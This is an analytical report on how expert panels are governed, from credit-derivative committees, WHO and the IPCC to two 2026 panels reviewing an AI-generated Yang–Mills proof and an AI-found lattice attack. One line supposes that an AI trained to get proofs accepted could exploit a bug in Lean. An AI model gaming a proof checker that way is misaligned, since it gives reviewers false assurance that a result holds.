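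Linklaters proposed adding three independent members, perhaps retired judges, and reasoned that together they could block a supermajority. Whether they could depends on how many trading firms are on the committee. ISDA (2024) consulted the market on a committee of eight dealers, four non-dealers and up to three independents. With three independents, the 12 trading firms voting together would have 12 of 15 votes, exactly the 80 percent needed, so the independents could not stop them. With today's 11 firms, the independents could block the vote, because 11 of 14 votes is less than 79 percent.

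The consultation also covered a rule that would let a simple majority send a question straight to an independent panel. That would help an honest committee with a hard case, but a captured majority would keep the case. The existing rule is safer because it lets a minority force a review.

The industry set up a separate governance committee in July 2025 to oversee the system and change its rules. In June 2026 ISDA (2026) announced that S&P Global Market Intelligence would become the committees' independent administrator, and described an agreed move towards a "non-market-participant decision-making body". The market has relied on judges with a stake in the outcome since 2009 and now plans to replace them, though few people accuse them of wrong decisions.

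### The 2022 mpox declaration

A single official can sometimes overrule an expert panel. In May 2022, mpox, then called monkeypox, began spreading in countries that had rarely seen it. WHO's emergency committee met on 23 June and advised against declaring an international emergency, by 11 votes to 3, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *WHO Director-General declares monkeypox a public health emergency of international concern* (2022).

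The committee met again on 21 July, by which time 72 countries had reported 14,533 cases. Fifteen of the 16 members took part, and they could not agree (WHO, 2022). In June they had listed nine things to watch, and only two had changed significantly. More countries were reporting their first cases, and cases had increased in parts of West and Central Africa. Supporters of a declaration argued that the outbreak met all three legal criteria and that a declaration would bring money and coordination. Opponents replied that the illness was usually mild, that cases were concentrated among men who have sex with men, and that WHO's assessment of the global risk had not changed. They also feared that a declaration would increase stigma and create needless demand for scarce vaccines.

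Tedros, the Director-General, declared an emergency on 23 July even though, by his account, nine members had opposed a declaration and six had supported one. EATG's *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency after expert panel fails to reach consensus* (2022) reports that no Director-General had done so without the committee's endorsement since the system began in 2005. He had the power to do this because the committee only advises him. By the time he ended the emergency in May 2023, countries had reported about 87,000 cases and 140 deaths. These figures do not settle who was right, because cases kept rising for weeks after the declaration and then fell, and either side could explain the fall.

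The Director-General's power to overrule the committee protects the public if the committee is captured or too cautious. But the Director-General could also reject a committee's sound advice to make a declaration, perhaps to please the affected country. A charter for a danger threshold could let a regulator impose safeguards after the panel rules that the threshold has not been reached, but not lift them after it rules that it has. When a ruling decides a payment between two companies, nobody should be able to overrule the panel, because both companies would lobby any official who could.

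### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC

Governments cannot overturn the IPCC's findings, but they can control how the summary for policymakers, the best-read part of each report, presents them. Delegates must agree on every sentence of the summary. Authors attend and can refuse wording that their chapters don't support. Governments accept the long chapters as a whole and do not edit them line by line. Oweke notes that governments also help define the questions and comment on drafts, while experts remain responsible for assessing the evidence and drafting the reports.

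Delegates made some of their heaviest cuts in Berlin in April 2014, when they approved the summary of a report on reducing emissions. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped to lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote in an open letter to the report's organisers that a smaller group of delegates had deleted almost three-quarters of the summary's section on that subject, including nearly all the explanations and examples. Any sentence that made one government uncomfortable was at risk. Delegates also removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. The full material stayed in the chapters, which far fewer people read.

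When governments must approve a summary sentence by sentence, as they do at the IPCC, a sound panel's findings can be left out, because any government can object to an awkward finding until the others agree to drop it. This approval does little to correct a captured panel, because the people who wrote the biased chapter would also judge which sentences it supports. Its advantage is that governments can hardly disown a summary later if they have agreed to every sentence. Tucker and colleagues call government approval the IPCC's sharpest independence problem, and complain that nobody has made clear whether governments could filter the UN AI panel's reports in the same way.

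A milestone panel depends less on political agreement, because the contract or the law already binds the parties. The claimant should be able to point out factual errors and trade secrets in a draft ruling, but not to negotiate its wording.

### What outsiders learn about disagreement

A panel that reports only yes or no, without the vote count, leaves out information that users need. Suppose that both answers were equally likely at the start, and that five members vote independently and are each right 70 percent of the time. After a yes by three votes to two, the probability that the company has reached the milestone is 70 percent, the same as after a yes from a single member. After four votes to one it is 93 percent, and after a unanimous yes it is 99 percent. The last two figures are too high for real panels, whose members share most of their evidence. But a narrow yes clearly falls short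 of the 80 percent standard suggested earlier for payments. A narrow no leaves a 30 percent chance that a danger is real, which is enough to require safeguards under a 20 percent standard.

The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees publish how each firm voted. In October 2017, for example, their *Determinations Committee Decision* (2017) listed the 15 firms that had all agreed that a later event at Novo Banco was a credit event. Named votes let outsiders compare a member's vote with its interests, but they may also discourage dissent. Some people told Linklaters that members had become reluctant to vote in the minority after firms that had done so were criticized or accused of voting for profit.

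Linklaters suggested publishing the reasons for the minority view as well as the majority's, so that readers could see that a dissent was reasonable. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Proposed Amendments to the ISDA Credit Derivatives Determinations Committee Rules* (March 2026) would instead have a committee try to publish the main factors behind each decision, but leave out dissenting views unless the voting members unanimously agreed to include them. One member of the majority could therefore keep the minority's reasons secret. If the votes were still public, readers would know which firms had dissented but not why, which could discourage dissent.

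WHO's mpox report set out the arguments on each side without saying who made them. This protects members from pressure and lets readers judge the arguments. But the report didn't give the vote count, so readers could not tell from it whether the committee had split 8 to 7 or 14 to 1.

The UN's scientific panel on AI revealed even less. Its preliminary report states that "no member endorses every point", which would be true whether each of the 40 members objected to a single word or 19 of them rejected the main conclusion. Tucker and colleagues objected that the panel's mandate includes documenting disagreement, and asked it to publish its threshold for consensus and how it treats minority positions. According to Oweke, the panel had no settled practice to follow because governments could not agree on detailed rules when they created it, so they left its co-chairs and vice-chairs to write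 them.

A milestone panel could publish its vote count and a signed or unsigned minority report with each ruling. Any dissenter should be able to write one without the majority's permission. If members fear for their careers, the panel could publish their names a year or two later. The delay would make it harder for outsiders to check for conflicts of interest in the meantime, so the members' declarations of interest should still be public from the start.

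Complete agreement can also be a warning sign. *When Consensus Acquits* argues that a sound panel is hardest to tell from a captured one when the vote is unanimous. It cites the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. Few companies would accept that rule in a contract, but a unanimous vote within days on a hard question gives whoever oversees the panel a reason to check whether the members worked independently.

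### Appeals and corrections

In 1986 the immunologist Thereza Imanishi-Kari published a paper in *Cell* with colleagues including the Nobel laureate David Baltimore. Margot O'Toole, a junior researcher in her laboratory, could not repeat some of the work and questioned the data. The dispute led to university inquiries, congressional hearings and a Secret Service examination of the laboratory's notebooks. In 1994 the US Office of Research Integrity concluded that Imanishi-Kari had committed misconduct on 19 counts and proposed a ten-year ban on federal research money.

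She appealed to a board within the Department of Health and Human Services, where two lawyers and a scientist heard the case afresh. She could now see the evidence and question the witnesses against her. In June 1996 the board rejected all 19 charges, ruling that the office had not proved them by a preponderance of the evidence. It found much of the office's case irrelevant, unreliable or inconsistent.

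The appeal corrected a ruling by an office that had acted as both investigator and judge. The Karolinska Institute's vice-chancellor had similar power, but he used it to set aside a correct finding and clear Macchiarini. The appeals board had no stake in the outcome and let both sides test the evidence in the open, while the vice-chancellor was judging his own institute's star. An appeal therefore protects against a captured panel only if the people who hear it are more independent than the panel.

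Who can appeal also affects the result. Suppose a panel is right 84 percent of the time, and an equally accurate appeal body decides independently. If only the claimant can appeal, it will appeal every no and accept every yes. When the correct answer is no, the chance of a wrong yes then rises from 16 percent to 29 percent, because either body can make the mistake. If a company can appeal a finding that its model is dangerous but nobody can appeal a finding that it isn't, the chance of missing a real danger rises by the same amount. One-sided appeals make sense in misconduct cases, where a wrong conviction can end a career. In milestone disputes, both sides should be able to appeal, and a regulator could act for the public when the question is about safety.

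New evidence needs a different route, because a panel may have ruled correctly on what it knew. Under ISDA's *Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees Rules* (2023), a committee can change an earlier decision about which debts count in a settlement if new information appears, but only by a supermajority. The rules also discourage weak challenges to the list of debts by making a firm that loses one pay the reasonable costs of the advice. A small bill would not deter a company with billions at stake, so a milestone panel's charter should also limit each side to one appeal and keep any safeguards in force until the appeal ends.

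## Two expert panels convened over AI results in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026 two groups of scientists assessed AI results for the public, and both started work without a published charter. Five physicists examined an OpenAI proof in quantum physics, and 21 cryptographers reviewed Anthropic's new attack on a kind of encryption. Neither ruling released a payment or imposed a legal duty. But both companies were preparing to sell shares, so they had a stake in how the experts described their results.

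### The physicists OpenAI approached

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe the strong and weak nuclear forces. The "pure" version leaves out matter and covers only force-carrying particles. Physicists have calculated with it for decades, but nobody had proved that its equations define a consistent theory in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. The usual approach to a proof is to define the theory on a grid of points, then show that its predictions converge as the grid becomes infinitely fine and infinitely large. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problems is to prove that such a theory exists and has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

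On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory exists, though the proof did not cover the mass gap. Its models had produced a written proof on 9 September and finished a version for the proof checker Lean on 16 October. The company also announced proofs for quantum chromodynamics, which adds quarks, and for what it described as a unified completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles.

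In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI called its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would each organise a group to understand a result and advise on how to release it. The Chinese technology site DoNews, in *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), listed the shepherds' tasks as understanding and verifying the proofs, writing readable explanations, checking which earlier work the proofs cited, and deciding how to make the material public, which gave them control over what everyone else could see.

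OpenAI chose David Gross to chair the physics panel. Gross shared a Nobel Prize for a discovery about Yang–Mills theory and is one of the founders of string theory. The physics blog 4gravitons interpreted the choice as an attempt to win approval from a leading figure in the field, since Gross is not known for this kind of mathematical work. Gross then chose Arthur Jaffe, Michael Douglas, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Jaffe has spent much of his career making theories like Yang–Mills mathematically rigorous, and he and Edward Witten wrote the official description of the prize problem. Douglas had followed progress on the problem for twenty years. Because OpenAI, the claimant, picked the chair, who then picked everyone else, it had more influence over the membership than it would have had under any of the appointment methods described earlier.

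Douglas, Gross and colleagues wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that they had neither expected nor solicited the claim. In their statements of 3 and 25 November, they neither declared nor ruled out payments from OpenAI or ties to it.

Gross's institute did have ties to OpenAI. He is a permanent member of the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) in Santa Barbara, which publishes the committee's statements, and KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* describes him as chairing "a scientific collaboration to interpret an AI result". Another permanent member, Nathaniel Craig, is a visiting scientist at OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*. Peter Woit of Columbia University, who covered the affair on his blog in posts including *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026), reports that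 KITP held a workshop on AI and physics that ended three days before OpenAI's announcement. All six organisers worked for OpenAI, one as an employee and five as visiting scientists. Craig told the audience that the workshop was not an OpenAI programme.

None of this shows that a committee member took money from OpenAI. But each of the five members could have settled the question in one sentence, and they had agreed to judge whether OpenAI had treated other people fairly.

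### The committee's rules

The committee published its rules and procedures on 3 November, eight days after the announcement. In the accompanying statement, Douglas and colleagues promised to give a full day's notice before releasing any AI-written material. They planned to release the Lean proof once they had checked it, and hoped to do so the following week.

The 1,147-page written proof would stay with the committee for longer. Members planned to study it, recruit others to help, and publish their own account of how it worked. Woit quotes two of the rules on credit: members would "not seek academic credit for the discoveries produced by AI models", but the group "should receive recognition for the understanding they develop".

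The first of those rules sensibly protects whoever did the original work. The other gave the members a professional interest in secrecy, because nobody else could compete with them to explain the manuscript while they held it. They may not have thought of it that way. Physicists who spend weeks reading a thousand pages of machine-written argument deserve some recognition, and the members would have intended the same rule for anyone they recruited. But their rules still rewarded them for delay, and they controlled how long the delay lasted.

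### What a Lean proof settles

A mathematician who writes a proof in Lean must state every definition and step in code. Lean checks that each step follows from the ones before. If it accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the definitions, and nobody has to trust the author. Lean is therefore well suited to AI, whose written proofs can run to hundreds of pages that no referee has time to read. People still have to decide whether the theorem in the code is the one the author announced.

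In November, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has promoted Lean for years, published a guide to this problem called *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He poses four questions about any collection of Lean code, especially one that an AI wrote. The first is whether the statement in the code matches the statement in the paper.

His example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no two positive whole numbers raised to a power above two add up to another whole number raised to the same power. A programmer can write this in two lines of Lean and get it wrong. Lean's whole numbers include zero, and zero cubed plus zero cubed equals zero cubed, so a version that doesn't require the numbers to be positive is false. Lean accepts the code anyway, because the code only states a claim.

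This mistake would come to light, because Lean would reject any attempted proof of a false statement. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. If the programmer had limited the powers to those between 3 and 100, Lean would accept a proof of the weaker statement, and a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" would believe that the author had proved the whole theorem.

Buzzard found this kind of gap in the large collection of AI-written mathematics that OpenAI released in October. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 (13 percent) had code that did not state the paper's main result. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper's fifth section. Buzzard points out that OpenAI never claimed the code covered the main results and had just supplied some code that went with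 each paper. He suspects that it published before finishing some of the formal proofs.

Matching the statements can take a lot of work. Axiom Math's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. That is decent evidence against a mistake that would make the classification false, such as leaving out a group, but weaker evidence against a definition so broad that it makes the theorem easier to prove.

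Buzzard next asks whether the code compiles, meaning whether Lean accepts all of it. When Anthropic asked him to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he tried to compile the 13 million lines on his own machine, which ran out of memory. He told the company he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic gave him access to a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A panel whose members cannot afford such a machine has to borrow one, possibly from the claimant. Lean itself has also had a bug that could have let a false proof through, and an AI trained to get proofs accepted might find another. Buzzard still regards a Lean proof as an important signal once someone has done the tests.

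### A theorem that was "a bit too weak"

The physicists' committee spent most of its first two weeks on Buzzard's first question. The members compared the definitions in OpenAI's code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and compared the code with the written proof. OpenAI had offered a formal theorem by which others could judge its claim, but the members found it "initially a bit too weak" to show that the company had constructed Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

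Without the committee, a correct proof of a slightly narrower theorem would have been released as a proof of the broader one. Running Lean would not have revealed the gap, because the code was valid.

The committee wrote its own test after seeing the evidence, which broke the rule suggested earlier that a milestone panel should make the question final before the deciding test. It had little choice, because OpenAI had written the original test alone and nobody had agreed on another. The change also made the claim harder to establish. Even so, a panel that wanted to help a claimant could write a test that sounded demanding but that it already knew the proof would pass. The committee published its assessment along with the code, so other specialists can judge whether the tests were strong enough.

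Woit does not think the result meets the terms of the prize problem. In their official description, Jaffe and Witten "specifically exclude weak-existence (compactness)" as a solution to the existence part. A compactness argument shows that a series of approximations stays within bounds, so some selection from the series must approach a limit, but it does not show what the limit is like or that there is only one. For example, the numbers 0.9, −0.9, 0.99, −0.99 and so on stay between −1 and 1, but half of them approach 1 and the other half −1. According to Woit, OpenAI proved existence in this weak sense, so its claim to have solved part of the prize problem was extremely misleading.

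Jaffe and Witten allow a compactness argument if other techniques establish the properties of the limit, such as the mass gap. Woit objects that OpenAI proved neither the mass gap nor anything comparable. The committee had answered a different question, whether OpenAI had constructed Yang–Mills theory at all, so Woit and the committee could both be right. Jaffe helped write the prize terms and was better placed than almost anyone to rule on them, but the committee did not mention the prize in its statement of 25 November. The Clay institute will have to decide on the prize, and its rules give it at least two years.

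The claim about the Standard Model had the same weakness in a cruder form. When the manuscript became public, Woit found that the "completion" was a theory based on a larger symmetry group, SU(5), with no Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass. He did not think it had anything to do with the Standard Model. By then, Craig's guest post on OpenAI's science blog described it more modestly as "the simplest unified Yang-Mills theory" that includes the Standard Model's force fields and matter particles.

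The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which its construction rests. In their first statement, the members had singled out the ideas of the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban as important elements of the proof. Lean cannot detect missing credit because it checks only whether a proof is valid, so the task falls to people who know the field's history. The nearest thing to a standard method is First Proof's October round, in which referees graded attribution separately from correctness.

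### The argument over secrecy

In its first statement, the committee justified keeping the proof secret by saying it might be wrong. Its members would check the proof, release the Lean code, and then work on understanding the written version.

Other scientists objected almost at once. AGMAI, a group of mathematicians formed to advise OpenAI on how to release its results, called for the details to be released immediately. A large group of prominent theorists later issued a statement criticising the practice of withholding such results. Lausson (2026) reported in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* that the committee announced on 9 November that it would release the Lean proof, and that the code appeared on GitHub the next day, with part of the material still missing.

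Woit made the most detailed case against the delay. OpenAI had announced its results to the world's press on 26 October, but nobody outside the committee had the proofs needed to challenge the announcement. He called the affair a publicity stunt and thought the committee was helping it along. He also thought the people with access had an unfair advantage. His argument became stronger when the code came out. Within hours, other groups were using AI agents to turn it into readable explanations and publish them, so outsiders could roughly reconstruct the document that the committee was still withholding.

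Woit is not a neutral observer, since he has criticised string theory for about two decades and Gross helped to found it. But his complaint about timing does not depend on what he thinks of Gross.

The committee replied on 25 November and conceded that there were good arguments on both sides. The members wanted a policy they could apply to anyone, and they felt responsible for checking an important claim before distributing it. They thought the check was worthwhile because it had turned up the weak theorem and the poor crediting. A "short, fixed period" of secrecy, they said, would let a group release the material with an account of what it establishes. They compared this with the preprint server arXiv, whose moderators hold papers for a few days, and argued that their own questions were harder and needed more time.

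The comparison with arXiv is only partly convincing. A physicist whose paper is waiting at arXiv can post it on her own website in the meantime and usually has not held a press launch. The committee's claim to even-handedness has a similar limit. It had also received several Yang–Mills proofs from other people, but they could publish their work whenever they liked, and only OpenAI had left publication to the committee.

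Openness would not have solved everything either. Woit describes a rival effort by Levent Alpöge and Ethan Sussman, who post their work publicly and say they have a proof for four dimensions. It runs to tens of thousands of pages, which nobody has checked and hardly anyone will read.

The committee then conceded that others should decide, writing that a policy of delay "should not be set by the group that applies it". It said physicists should settle the policy in an open discussion, preferably under a professional society, and that it would delay nothing in the meantime. It released all the remaining OpenAI material that day, 30 days after the announcement. The members marked each item as unassessed, listed the problems they already knew of, and made clear that they were not endorsing the material.

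The committee's rules on credit are a good reason for this conclusion, though the members did not cite them. A group that gains from exclusive access should not decide how long it lasts, even if it would have chosen a reasonable period. A rule that others set in advance would also apply to claimants nobody has thought of yet, whereas this committee already had one company's manuscript when it was deciding.

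A professional society might not do much better. It could take a year to reach a policy, and some of its leading members may hold posts at AI companies, as the six workshop organisers did. But it would hear from people who wanted to read the proofs as well as people who already could. The committee's temporary rule is easier to trust because it goes against the committee's own interest.

Immediate release will also mislead some journalists and students, who will find the quantum chromodynamics proof on a site run by a Nobel laureate's committee and overlook the word "unassessed". That seems acceptable for a physics proof, since a mistaken belief about quarks does little harm before someone corrects it. Immediate release would be reckless for a result that could hurt people as soon as it became public.

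### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

The other panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), dealt with results of that kind. By late November, rumours were spreading online that AI had broken some of the encryption that protects the internet. On 29 November, Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that researchers had formed the group and that no public evidence confirmed a practical break.

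The cryptographers convened their own panel, CIRG, which advises on how to disclose a break, tell the people affected, and plan for the next one. Its 21 members serve in a personal capacity, and its website lists their affiliations. Most are professors, at universities including Stanford, MIT and EPFL in Switzerland. Four have a business affiliation, either alone or alongside another one. Vadim Lyubashevsky works at IBM Research, and Justin Thaler is affiliated with the venture capital firm a16z. Vinod Vaikuntanathan is affiliated with Duality Technologies and Jonathan Rouach with QEDIT, and both companies sell cryptographic software.

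The more important interests are professional. Lyubashevsky helped design both encryption standards that CIRG assessed, and other members laid some of the mathematical groundwork for them. They know the standards as well as anyone and would have reason to be sorry if the standards failed. Readers cannot learn who designed what from an affiliation list, although any cryptographer would know.

Anthropic shared a collection of mathematical results with "several of us" on 16 November, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). CIRG published the assessment on 30 November, the same day Anthropic published the results, so the members who saw them early had 14 days. They did not name themselves or say who drafted the text.

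### What CIRG found

A large quantum computer, if anyone built one, would break much of today's encryption, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has issued "post-quantum" standards. Two of these are ML-KEM, which lets computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which signs messages. Both are based on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. A typical problem is to solve a large set of linear equations when each answer has a small random error. The standards give the equations a repeating structure to keep keys short, and cryptographers have long worried that an attacker might exploit that structure.

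An internal Anthropic model found a way to do so with a quantum computer. In the standards, *n* is the size of each structured block and *k* is the number of blocks. For a fixed *k*, the number of steps in the new attack grows roughly as *n* to the power log *n*, a rate mathematicians call quasi-polynomial. In previous attacks, it grew almost exponentially. If every constant were one, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would raise the number of steps from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹² for an exponential attack, but only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹ for a quasi-polynomial one.

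Those figures illustrate the growth but leave out constants that matter enormously in practice. CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The smallest version of ML-KEM is meant to be about as hard to break as a 128-bit key, which an attacker could find in about 2¹²⁸ guesses. The new attack therefore needs far more operations than the old ones, which were already infeasible.

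Both standards also reach higher security levels by adding blocks while keeping *n* fixed at 256, which is not the kind of scaling the attack exploits. The number of blocks, *k*, appears in the exponent of the attack's running time, so extra blocks still make the attack much slower.

The same distinction arose over Yang–Mills. Anthropic's theorem is about how the attack scales, and a bank can't use a proof of it, however carefully checked, to decide whether to replace its software. CIRG had to work out what the theorem implied for two specific systems. It used AI models, which it did not name, to help optimise the attack and estimate its cost. If they were Anthropic's, CIRG relied on the claimant's own product to measure how serious the discovery was.

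CIRG concluded that organisations should continue moving to the new standards, because today's encryption would need far fewer quantum resources to break. But it expected someone to improve the attack soon. It recommended using the highest security level that each application can support, combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and building systems that can swap one scheme for another quickly. It also strongly urged NIST to standardise more diverse alternatives, even if they are less efficient. This last recommendation would reduce the world's reliance on the standards that Lyubashevsky helped to design, which is some evidence that his interest did not decide the outcome.

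The assessment is weaker where it relies on what Anthropic did not find. The company reported no better non-quantum attack on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on "unstructured" lattices, which lack the repeating pattern. CIRG treated this, along with some supporting theorems, as meaningful evidence that mainstream unstructured systems are secure. How much a failed search shows depends on the effort behind it, and CIRG gave no details of that effort. Its members evidently saw the problem, because they asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems they had failed to break, and how much work they had put into each.

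### NIST's statement and the weaknesses nobody can see

NIST (2026) reported on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. Neither NIST nor CIRG thinks the attack currently threatens ML-KEM or ML-DSA in practice, but CIRG was more worried about the future. NIST is an interested party because it chose the standards and would have to explain a failure to everyone it had told to adopt them. CIRG's agreement as an outside group therefore adds some support to NIST's assurance, though less than it would if none of its members had worked on the same standards.

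On 2 December US agencies revealed that, apart from the lattice papers, AI companies had privately disclosed findings that affected some encryption now in use. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They named no algorithms. They said that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said that they were consulting the government closely on what to disclose and when.

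No independent panel had publicly confirmed any of this. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that people were panicking for lack of solid information while the experts who could explain the situation stayed quiet. He wanted the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk. He also wanted NIST to speak for the government instead of the National Security Agency, which breaks codes as well as protecting them.

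The physicists' rule of releasing everything until the community has agreed on a policy would be dangerous here, because a published method could help attackers before banks and hospitals had switched. Their other principle still applies, because the decision about how long to stay silent rests with two companies that have a commercial interest in how the news appears and a government that has an interest in other countries' codes. Soghoian's proposal would let independent cryptographers confirm that the weaknesses are serious, and perhaps that secrecy is needed, without publishing the mathematics.

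### The two panels side by side

| | Yang–Mills committee | Cryptography Incident Review Group |
|---|---|---|
| **Convener** | OpenAI approached Gross, who chose the other four | The cryptographers themselves |
| **Question** | Is the proof correct, does it establish what OpenAI announced, and does it credit earlier work fairly? | How far do Anthropic's results weaken lattice encryption, and what should users do? |
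| **Ties** | Statements of 3 and 25 November don't mention any; Gross's institute has links to OpenAI | Affiliations listed; some members helped to create the systems under review |
| **Access** | OpenAI's manuscripts and Lean code, before the public | Anthropic's results, shared early with several members |
| **Time** | 15 days from the announcement to the first release, 30 to the last | 14 days before publication |
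| **Output** | Assessment of pure Yang–Mills theory, Lean code, and other items marked unassessed | Short public assessment with recommendations |
| **Means of correction** | Later assessments by the committee; outsiders can check the released files | No stated procedure; outsiders can check the published papers |

Neither panel had an appeal body, but outsiders could eventually check both rulings for mistakes because the underlying work was public. Anyone can run OpenAI's Lean code or recalculate the cost of Anthropic's attack. Outsiders could not do the same for a ruling based on confidential evidence, such as the passages Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

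The order of events probably explains much of the difference in how the two panels fared. Anthropic showed several cryptographers its results, waited two weeks, and published on the same day as their assessment, so Otto could report the discovery and the reviewers' reassurance together in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026). OpenAI announced first and left the checking for later, so its account of the proof went unchallenged for two weeks and its account of the Standard Model result for a month. It had finished the Lean proof ten days before the announcement and could have given the committee that time.

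OpenAI may have feared that a rival would publish first, since Alpöge and Sussman were working on the same problem in public. Anthropic's method also had a drawback, as rumours of broken encryption were circulating while the results were still private. It is also easier to keep results private for a fortnight when nothing has been broken yet.
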